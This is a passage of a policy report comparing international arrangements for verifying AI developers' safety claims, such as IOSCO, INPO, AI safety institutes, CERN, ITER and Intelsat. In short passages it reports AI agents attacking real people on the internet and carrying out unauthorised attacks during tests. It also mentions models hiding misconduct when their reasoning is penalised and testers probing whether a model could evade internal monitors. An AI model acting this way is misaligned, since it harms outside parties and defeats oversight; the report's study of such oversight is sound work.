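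IOSCO counted 131 signatories to the original memorandum in its work programme for 2026, and Mondo Visione (2026) names Belize as the latest. Signatories exchanged information 56 times in 2003 and 5,532 times in 2021, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. The enhanced version has far fewer signatories. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* implies a total of 30 in May 2025.

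IOSCO pressed members to sign the memorandum by making it a requirement for full membership. In 2013 it also resolved to reduce the influence of those that still had not signed, saying they offered "potential safe havens" for wrongdoers (CMS, *IOSCO*, 2013). This is better evidence than the nuclear case offers that an organisation can admit members on easy terms and later get them to accept stricter ones. It helped that most governments wanted to catch fraudsters and that regulators who had not signed could not count on foreign help with their own cases.

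IOSCO's memorandum is the closest precedent for making access to private records a condition of membership, because the necessary law must be in place before an applicant can join. States can join the Chemical Weapons Convention before they pass the laws it requires. An AI regulator applying to a body modeled on IOSCO would have to prove that it could compel a developer to hand over training logs and unpublished test results, and to let officials query an unreleased model. It would also have to show that neither trade secrecy nor export controls would prevent it from sharing its findings.

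The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would both fail such a test today. No American federal agency has a general power to inspect developers, and Chinese law restricts the transfer of data to foreign authorities. Applying the test honestly would therefore exclude both countries until they changed their laws. Each would at least learn which legal changes the other still had to make.

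The precedent is weaker in other ways. A foreign regulator receives records that it has requested for a particular investigation, whereas an international inspectorate would read them routinely. The memorandum is not legally binding, and a regulator may refuse a request that conflicts with its country's essential national interest. Refusals on that ground would be much more common in AI, because a developer could lose an expensive advantage if its reward settings reached a rival, while a stockbroker loses little when a foreign agency learns who owns an account. Even auditors' working papers were sensitive enough to cause a long dispute between the United States and China over inspecting Chinese audit firms.

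### AI proposals that rely on national authorities

Some Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed a body that would audit national AI rules. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Participants at the 2024 meeting in Venice included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao (Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, 2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to make sure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including registering models, disclosing information about them and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response.

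Under the IDAIS statement, developers would have to prove to their own national authorities that their systems stayed within agreed limits. Each state would require its own companies to give independent auditors enough access to staff, systems and records to check their claims. States might later use new technical methods to verify one another's claims directly, and could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Experts from rival countries agreed on this arrangement, though they were not speaking for their governments.

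*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules. Belfield contrasts this with Trager and colleagues' plan but calls the difference one of degree. The agency would first compare what companies publish with national regulations and independent auditors' findings, then monitor chips remotely, and finally visit data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its standard inspection text.

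To persuade states to join, Belfield would have members agree not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certified system of regulation. A state could not escape this by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon goes out of date. The threat would work best on countries that buy chips for ambitious AI projects, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and develop many of the leading models. Belfield expects China to stay outside, so his agency might have the most power over the states whose models matter least to the dispute.

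*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that includes both the United States and China. Government AI safety institutes would test any model above a computing threshold at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes would need to accept one another's results, because each may be able to get deep access only to models developed in its own country.

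Scholefield and colleagues cite joint tests by the British and American institutes, carried out under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as evidence that such cooperation is practical. The tests are encouraging, but they involved close allies. Accepting a rival's results would be harder, because State B would have to trust State A's institute about the model it doubted. They partly recognise this problem and suggest that an international institution could carry out some inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

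### Keeping secrets at home

The best argument for auditing regulators is that it keeps trade secrets in the country where they originated. Trager and colleagues describe the national regulator as a "firewall" between developers and the international body. They argue that if international staff examined the most advanced companies, some would probably learn valuable techniques, and spies could steal whatever the body stored. An official who audits only a national regulator's procedures has no reason to know a developer's reward settings.

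Setting the standards could still reveal some secrets. To decide how much computing power should trigger oversight, for example, the body might need to know how efficient the newest training methods were. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a threshold without explaining the technical reasons for it. Other states would have less reason to accept such a recommendation, especially if it favoured the recommending state's companies.

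The design is also less intrusive for companies, which would deal mainly with officials who work under their own country's laws. It seems to appeal to at least one large AI company, Microsoft, which employed two of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 proposal. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) also presents ICAO and the FATF among its institutional models for AI.

Supporters also expect a quicker start, but founding an organisation is easier than getting its audits running. In 1944, fifty-two governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, and Trager and colleagues thought states could settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. However, ICAO launched its regular, mandatory audits only in January 1999, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*, more than half a century after governments signed the convention.

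An international body can also audit national regulation only where it exists. In 2023 Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would soon begin to regulate their developers, probably with licences. The United States still has no federal licensing system for AI models. A certification body founded now would have to fail the United States, its most important member, or wait for Congress to legislate, or set its standards low enough for existing American rules to pass.

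### A regulator that protects its own companies

A government that wants its developers to beat foreign competitors may prefer a regulator that has impressive procedures but asks few hard questions. The international auditors would see trained staff, a clear law and a tidy file on each model, but they might not discover that the staff had accepted whatever the company told them.

This can happen without bad faith. The United States scores well above average in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the flight-control software that forced the planes' noses down. AI regulators would probably depend on developers even more, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

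Joint audits are one remedy, and their best precedent also comes from the 737 MAX. After the crashes, the FAA invited regulators from nine other jurisdictions, including China and the EU, to review how it had approved the plane's flight controls. They found no assessment of the software as a complete, integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA. Chinese officials thus helped examine an American regulator's handling of a major American product, but only by invitation and after hundreds of people had died.

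Peer review routinely brings in foreign experts. The FATF's assessors come from other governments, and its members debate each report before publishing it. Such reviewers know the work and are hard to fool, but each comes from a country that will also be reviewed. Few governments have the necessary AI experts, so the reviewers would often be from either close allies or the main rivals of the state under review.

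The body could also test the regulator's work directly. It might choose a few completed inspections at random and repeat them at the regulator's office, without taking any logs away. Its staff might also accompany national inspectors on a visit to a developer. ICAO already does something similar in its separate audits of aviation security. CAAT's *Thailand Concludes ICAO USAP-CMA Audit with Significant Improvements in Aviation Security* (2025) lists two airports among the audit sites. These methods would make it much harder for a regulator to shield a company, but they would also bring the check closer to an inspection of the developer and show international staff some of what the firewall was meant to keep from them.

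Trager and colleagues would let a state ask the international body to monitor its companies directly. This would help small countries that could not afford an expert regulator. A state trying to protect its developers would not ask, but other states could make such monitoring a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and might make ordinary certification less attractive.

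All these remedies depend on a believable threat, and trade sanctions are less believable against a very large economy. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership but did not put it on either list. Losing certification could hurt a country like Thailand badly, but other members would probably find a reason to renew the United States' certificate. Otherwise they would have to refuse goods made with the help of American AI, which by now would include a large share of what they buy.

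### What State B would learn

Suppose State A belongs to a certification body and State B repeats its doubts about the disputed model. The body can ask State A's regulator whether the law lets officials read training logs, whether they read the logs for this model, and whether they knew what to look for, but it cannot ask the developer for anything.

If the regulator had read only the developer's written policy against putting pressure on the model's reasoning, it could have missed an accident like Google's. The body would record a serious fault, and State A would have to correct it, perhaps by hiring better inspectors. That might improve supervision of later models but would not settle the dispute about this one. If the regulator had examined the logs and repeated the sabotage tests, the body could confirm that the regulator's work was competent. State B would have some reason to believe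 the developer if it also believed that State A's officials had reported honestly.

If the body added a memorandum like IOSCO's, State B's regulator could request evidence from State A's regulator, which would already have proved that it could compel the developer to answer. State A would be unlikely to hand over the complete logs, but it could let foreign officials watch its inspectors run an agreed program on the logs and then share only the result. It could do the same for the sabotage tests and let the visitors supply some of the questions. State A might refuse on grounds of national interest. The body could then lower State A's rating for cooperation, but no foreign officials would have seen the logs, and State A's own officials might not have seen them either.

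## Access that companies grant voluntarily

A developer can open its files to outsiders without waiting for its government to sign a treaty or train a regulator. It might show its training logs to someone it trusts even if its government never asks for them. Nuclear power companies have voluntarily opened their plants to one another since the early 1980s. Much of what governments know about private AI models also comes from agreements that developers were free to refuse.

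### Peer review among nuclear operators

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world copied the idea and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. WANO's members are operators rather than governments, and they run practically all the world's commercial reactors, including those in Russia and China.

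INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. Many of the reviewers work for other utilities. They watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews, read internal records and interview staff, then compare their findings with written performance standards. The team presents the plant's strengths and weaknesses to its chief executive, and the plant draws up a plan to correct the weaknesses. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Between visits, members report their own mishaps, which INPO analyses and circulates. WANO's reviews are similar but happen about every four years, with a follow-up in between. The AI equivalent would be a team of engineers from Google, Anthropic and a Chinese developer spending two weeks at OpenAI's offices reading its training logs.

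Nuclear operators accept all this partly because an accident at one company can ruin the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The US Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor an operator runs. The utilities also had few secrets to protect. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a better maintenance routine at one plant took no customers from another.

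Nuclear plant operators also disclose more to INPO because it publishes neither its reports nor its grades. Their chief executives do learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. INPO gave its analyses of mishaps to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC did not release them. When a campaign group sued to see them, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop providing such information. An AI association could offer developers the same protection, but State B would then never read the report on the model it was worried about.

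INPO's reviews are not entirely voluntary. The NRC requires plant owners to carry property insurance, and the main supplier is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can also close a plant, and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania it took a closure to make the owner act on problems that INPO had criticised for years. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board to blame senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

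It is hard to say how much peer review has improved safety. Unplanned automatic shutdowns of American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but over the same period regulation changed and larger companies bought many of the plants. Peer review also missed serious dishonesty. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, a WANO member, admitted that its staff had falsified safety inspection records for years, including at Fukushima. The falsification was discovered because a contractor's former inspector reported it to the Japanese regulator. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, WANO made its reviews more frequent.

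### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six companies had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, about attacks and misuse, and about capabilities that might threaten public safety.

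This resembles INPO's circulation of mishap reports, but the Frontier Model Forum has nothing like INPO's visits or grades. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, for example, describes how the field tests for dangerous capabilities without presenting any one company's methods. State B could learn from it what a good test looks like, but not whether State A's developer had run one.

AI developers mostly lack the conditions that made nuclear operators so open. They compete directly for customers and staff, and a developer that learned how a rival scored its models' attempts during training could use the method within weeks. Competitors that exchange too much information may also break antitrust law. No mutual insurer requires a review before covering a developer, and no US regulator can close an AI laboratory the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

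The oil industry has already tried to copy INPO under similar conditions. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, while acknowledging that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology. It also warned against putting the institute under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying association, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety there. AI developers are more like oil companies than like the utilities of 1979, so an AI version of INPO would probably start out weak.

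Governments could give developers more reason to accept inspection by requiring them to insure against catastrophic harm and to share the cost of any one company's accident. Each developer would then have a reason to want its rivals inspected, and the insurer would have a reason to ask for the results. But nobody has a good way to price the risk from a frontier model, whereas nuclear insurers know what a reactor is worth and roughly what can go wrong with it.

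### Companies as members beside states

Companies could also belong to the international body itself. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that technology companies control so much of AI that governments should bring them into the negotiations. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, but the argument holds regardless of his position, because a treaty among states can leave out the only parties that hold the evidence needed to check safety claims.

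International bodies have included companies and other non-government groups in several ways. Each country in the International Labour Organization sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. Companies can join the technical sectors of the International Telecommunication Union and help write its standards, but only states vote on its treaties. For Intelsat, a satellite venture, governments signed one agreement and telecommunications operators signed another.

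A company that takes a seat on a verification body must also promise access to its files when it joins, because the seat alone does not provide it. The best precedent is the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement founded in 1999 and fund equally. Sports federations and national anti-doping agencies accept WADA's code by signing it, which gives WADA a claim against them under private law. In 2018, WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that Russia handed over data from a Moscow laboratory suspected of hiding positive tests. WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019 and found that somebody had deleted and altered parts of it, because it differed from an earlier copy that a whistleblower had given them. WADA imposed four years of sanctions, which a sports arbitration court later cut to two.

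An AI body could write similar contracts. On joining, a developer would agree to let inspectors query any of its frontier models and read the logs and test records, and to take disputes to arbitration. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce arbitrators' decisions. The developer would choose whether to join, but after joining it would not be free to refuse inspectors' requests. The Russian case also shows that a party may tamper with records before handing them over, which is a strong argument for making developers lodge digital fingerprints of their logs as they write them.

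An AI body would lack the sanction that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has over athletes, who have no other Olympics to enter if it excludes them. A developer could leave the AI body and keep selling its models unless governments or large customers insisted on membership. Courts may also refuse to enforce an arbitrator's decision that conflicts with their country's basic public policy, so a state could still protect a developer that had agreed to arbitration. If companies had votes, the rules would have to stop them from voting on their own inspections and probably on their rivals'.

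### What the British institute sees

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have obtained the deepest access that companies have given governments by agreement. Britain's opened in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

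According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI. It tested a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before release. It has also attacked the monitoring systems that developers use internally, to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them.

A test in July 2026 gives the best evidence of how deep this access goes. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests, and that customers cannot buy the models without those filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms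 that the safeguards were off. Some of the agents then acted against real people on the open internet, so both organisations had to agree how to handle the transcripts.

Those terms appear in the institute's October 2026 report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, a small number of researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see versions without the sensitive details. The institute was also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. The institute's researchers could read the complete written reasoning of every model they analysed, not just a summary.

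Järviniemi and colleagues did not have access to the training process. They suspected that something in the models' training had contributed to the behaviour, but they lacked the information to explain it with confidence. An inspector with the same access could not check whether a developer had put pressure on its model's reasoning.

The institute had the records of this test because it had run the test itself. A developer's own evaluation records are harder to obtain in full, even from a cooperative company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million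 transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review improved the company's own knowledge. An inspector who had accepted the first set of transcripts as complete would have been wrong, even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

### The American centre and Australia's memorandum

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and joint research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI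 had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The agreements are mainly for testing models, so CAISI would probably need further consent to read a developer's training logs.

CAISI and the developers it tests are in the same country, and an agreement across borders can promise much less. The memorandum that Anthropic signed with the Australian Government (2026) on 1 April promises "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but doesn't mention private models, safeguards or test records. It is a statement of intent without legal effect, and it commits neither side to any future arrangement. Anthropic goes further in its own announcement, saying it will share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. It may well do so, but Australia would have no legal claim if it did not.

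The British and Australian AI institutes have very different access, although both depend on voluntary agreements. Britain's had technical staff and three years of working relations with the developers, while Australia's was still being set up in May 2026. Companies usually give more access to testers who can tell them something useful about their models, so a new international body might need to hire expert staff before it could expect much access.

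### When the home government objects

A willing developer may not be able to grant access on its own. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for sharing new models with the American government 30 days before wider release, and disclaimed any intention of creating a licensing system. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, though the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Although the White House still called participation voluntary, by August the government was also choosing which organisations could use the most advanced models early, according to sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

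In early September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute beforehand. Only American organisations received it at first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company as saying it was working with the American government to widen access. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or the American government had decided to leave the institute out.

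The government's role became clearer later that month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all of which went on sale on 22 September. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report on 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

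That is a short time, but the three models were on the market throughout, so the institute had lost its chance to test them before release. The government had only made a request, to one of its closest allies. It could treat a rival's inspectors much more harshly, and developers that depend on the government for export licences and contracts would have good reason to comply.

### The international network of institutes

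Ten institutes or equivalent offices founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026. China is not a member, and whether it should be is disputed.

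The network mainly contributes to testing methods. If institutes in ten jurisdictions measure the same thing in the same way, each has more reason to believe the others' results. Members have run several joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A later one tested how AI agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first document on best practice. None of this required a company to share anything private with all ten institutes. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the participants could compare their methods without negotiating over access.

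Membership of the network does not entitle one institute to see what a company has given another. The network has no treaty, and each institute gets access to a private model on terms it has agreed with the developer. Two members can share access if they and the company want to. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to share access to models, according to UK AISI. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though the developers were cooperating with both institutes. Britain's agreement with Australia is more modest. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions sharing information, expertise and research, but not companies' models.

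Institutes have good reason not to share the material a company gives them, because a developer that expected ten governments to see its private model would probably show less to the first one. But this disadvantages members without much bargaining power. Kenya, for example, can help write the testing methods but may never get to use them on a frontier model before release.

### The UN's scientific panel

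The United Nations has a more widely representative body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. It is separate from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The Secretary-General proposes 40 candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the list must balance regions and sexes. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and must declare conflicts of interest. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

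The panel assesses existing research and reports on it each year, without telling governments what to do. It has no right to demand private models, training logs or evaluation records. A company could volunteer such evidence, but it would have little reason to give secrets to a panel that writes for the public. The panel could explain to State B how strongly a penalty on written reasoning tends to make a model hide its misconduct, but it could not establish whether State A's developer had applied one.

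### What voluntary access is worth

Voluntary access has been quick. The British institute began testing models before release within about three months of opening, while the United States took 18 months just to pass its chemical weapons act. Voluntary access has also gone deeper in practice than access under law. By December 2026, the European Commission had not visibly used its power to evaluate models, while the British institute, which had no such power, had tested seven models with their cyber filters off.

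Trust may explain part of the difference, since a company does not expect a fine for showing a problem to a research institute. Testers who depend on companies' goodwill may avoid annoying them, though the British institute has not done so so far. On 28 September, during the interruption, it published results in which OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, and cannot know which questions it chose not to pursue.

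The more serious weakness is that companies choose what to show. Careful developers with good results have the most reason to take part, while a developer that was hiding something could decline, or could offer the model but withhold the logs. A refusal would be a warning sign if nearly all developers gave access routinely, but it can also have innocent causes, and it may be unclear who refused, as with Mythos 5.1. The terms matter most when a company faces a serious accusation. It then has more to lose by opening its files than it did when it signed up, and nothing in a memorandum like Australia's would stop it from withdrawing.

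INPO's experience suggests that voluntary access works best when refusal has consequences. Its members admit reviewers willingly, but they also know that the insurer and the regulator would notice if they stopped. Governments could create similar pressure in AI by buying models only from developers that have signed an access contract. This would bind developers that want government business, which today include most of the American ones, but would have no effect on a developer whose own government told it to refuse.

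### An invitation from the developer in State A

State A's developer still says that it put no pressure on its model's written reasoning and that the model passed its sabotage tests. If no law requires the developer to prove either claim, the kind of agreement it has made determines what inspectors can see.

| Arrangement | Private model | Training logs | Evaluation records | What State B learns |
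|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association like the Frontier Model Forum | No | No | Only what the developer reports | General good practice |
| Peer review like WANO's | Reviewers watch staff run tests | Yes, if members have agreed to show them | Yes, on the same condition | Nothing, unless the developer releases the report |
| Agreement like the British institute's | Yes, with safeguards off | No | The institute's own; the developer's if it offers them | Whatever the institute may publish |
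| Memorandum like Australia's | Only by further agreement | Only by further agreement | Only by further agreement | Probably findings that the developer chose to share |
| Membership contract with a duty of access | Yes | Yes | Yes | The body's finding, if the contract allows it |

The British arrangement would be the most useful of those AI developers have already accepted. Testers could repeat the sabotage tests without the safety filters and read all of the model's reasoning. If they caught the model committing sabotage, the second claim would be in serious doubt, but finding none would reassure State B only slightly, and the testers would then have to ask for the reward settings.

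The developer might agree, since the settings would clear it if it is telling the truth, and it could limit the risk by letting the testers run an agreed program on the logs at its own offices. But it can look at the logs before it answers. If it found an accident like Google's, it might disclose it, as Google did, or it might refuse, saying that the settings were too commercially sensitive to show. State B could not tell whether a refusal was honest. With a membership contract, the developer would have promised access before it knew what the logs contained, and an arbitrator could order it to keep that promise. State A could still ask the developer to withhold access, as the White House did when British testers were waiting for new models.

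## Research organisations and jointly owned laboratories

European states have shared a physics laboratory, CERN, since 1954, and people who want governments to develop or study AI together often call for a "CERN for AI". If State B owned part of an AI laboratory, it might expect to see the training logs without asking permission. Shared ownership gives states a good view of the laboratory they share, but State B's dispute concerns a laboratory it does not own.

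### CERN

CERN, near Geneva, runs the world's most powerful particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Twelve states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, all European except Israel. Each member has one vote in the Council, which approves the budget and the research programmes. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, each member sends two delegates to the Council, one for its government and one for its scientists.

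CERN's members pay according to national income. Its published scale for 2026 has Germany owing 252 million Swiss francs and Estonia 2 million, yet their votes count equally. Eleven associate members, including India and Ukraine, pay less and have no vote. The United States is only an observer.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Outsiders can therefore see nearly all the science that members can. More than 600 institutes use the facilities, many of them in countries that have never joined. In return for their money, members mostly get control over which machines CERN builds and how much it spends.

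The convention also requires members to help scientific information circulate, but each may withhold anything whose release it considers contrary to its security. It gives no member a right to inspect another's own laboratories. When France, a founding member of CERN, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, the other members had no right under the convention to visit the bomb's designers.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's Council but could hardly copy its rule on publication, because publishing a dangerous model's weights would give everyone the model. The laboratory's founders would have to decide which secrets each member could see, a question CERN has mostly avoided.

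### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, had to address that question because fusion may one day be a valuable industry. Its members also include rivals. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) lists seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom.

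ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. They have their own industries make agreed parts of the reactor, send these parts to France, and lend staff. Votes on the council reflect the size of each member's contribution, but members must agree unanimously to set the total budget, choose the Director-General or admit new members.

Because companies in seven jurisdictions make the parts, ITER's treaty sets rules on who may use the knowledge used to make them. It separates "background" knowledge, which a member already had or developed outside the project, from "generated" knowledge, which the project creates. Members share both mainly through licences, according to ITER's summary, but trade secrets get more protection.

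| Knowledge | Owner | What the ITER Organization gets | What other members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member or its contractor | The member or contractor | A free, irrevocable licence | The same for public fusion research; a commercial licence on terms as good as other customers get |
| Generated by ITER's own staff | The ITER Organization | Full ownership | The same two licences |
| Background, not secret | The original owner | A free, irrevocable licence if the project needs it | The same for public fusion research; the owner's best efforts to make it available commercially |
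| Background, trade secret | The original owner | A free licence to build, run and repair the reactor and to satisfy safety regulators | The owner's best efforts to license the secret or supply the part, for payment |

Under these rules, an AI laboratory could train models with reward settings that State A's developer had brought into the project as a trade secret, while State B, a part-owner, had no right to read them. The logs of a joint training run would count as generated knowledge, which members share more freely. But a licence to use an invention is different from permission to read the records behind it, so the founders would need to grant that permission separately.

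Every two years, ITER's council appoints a Management Assessor, a kind of inspector with full access to the organisation's staff, books and records. Nobody has an equivalent right in the members' own laboratories. The treaty does not require members to transfer technology in breach of their export controls, and it leaves them free to use whatever they develop independently. The United States has a laser fusion facility in California that supports its nuclear weapons programme, and membership of ITER gives China no right to visit it.

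### Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system, had both member states and telecommunications companies as investors. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recounts that the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone but wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. Interim agreements gave the United States about 60% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions required a further 12.5%, so it had to win some European support.

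The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, had two tiers. Governments signed a treaty as parties and had one vote each in an assembly that considered general policy. Each party chose a signatory, usually a telecommunications company or public authority, to sign a second agreement and provide the capital. The American signatory was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. A signatory's share of the investment depended on how much it used the satellites. Its votes on the board that ran the business depended on its investment, up to a limit of 40% of the total vote.

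The advantage of two tiers for an AI body is that they could bind the developer as well as its home state. The state would promise access in the treaty and the developer would promise it in the second agreement, so neither could later say that the promise was someone else's. Intelsat's signatories instead promised capital and received satellite services, profits and technical information about the shared system.

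Intelsat's members learned much less about other satellites. American export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military systems. Under the permanent agreements, a member that planned a separate international system first had to inform and consult Intelsat. This is closer to a duty to disclose outside projects than anything in the CERN or ITER treaties. But the rule was meant to prevent technical interference and lost business. It exempted systems built for national security and did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system in 1971.

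### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest adapting Intelsat to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match the most capable people at almost any economically valuable mental work. They see Intelsat as a useful addition to models such as CERN because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses. The United States and a few allies could agree quickly on interim terms, as they did for satellites, and leave the harder questions for later. A small group of founders might have full access to the technology, and later members might have less.

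MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat would be a good pattern to follow if governments built AGI together, but not that governments should do so. They acknowledge that AGI will matter more to armed forces than satellites did, which could make the United States less willing to share it. Governments also did much of the early work on satellites, whereas private companies lead in AI and would have to be persuaded, bought out or compelled.

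MacAskill gives a more concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. A further 10% would go to countries that kept the project's rules, and other investors could buy the rest. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. The project would hire one or more existing developers to do the work.

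Several precautions in the plan guard against what the United States, as the largest owner, might do with the shared model. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding state would have a switch to shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

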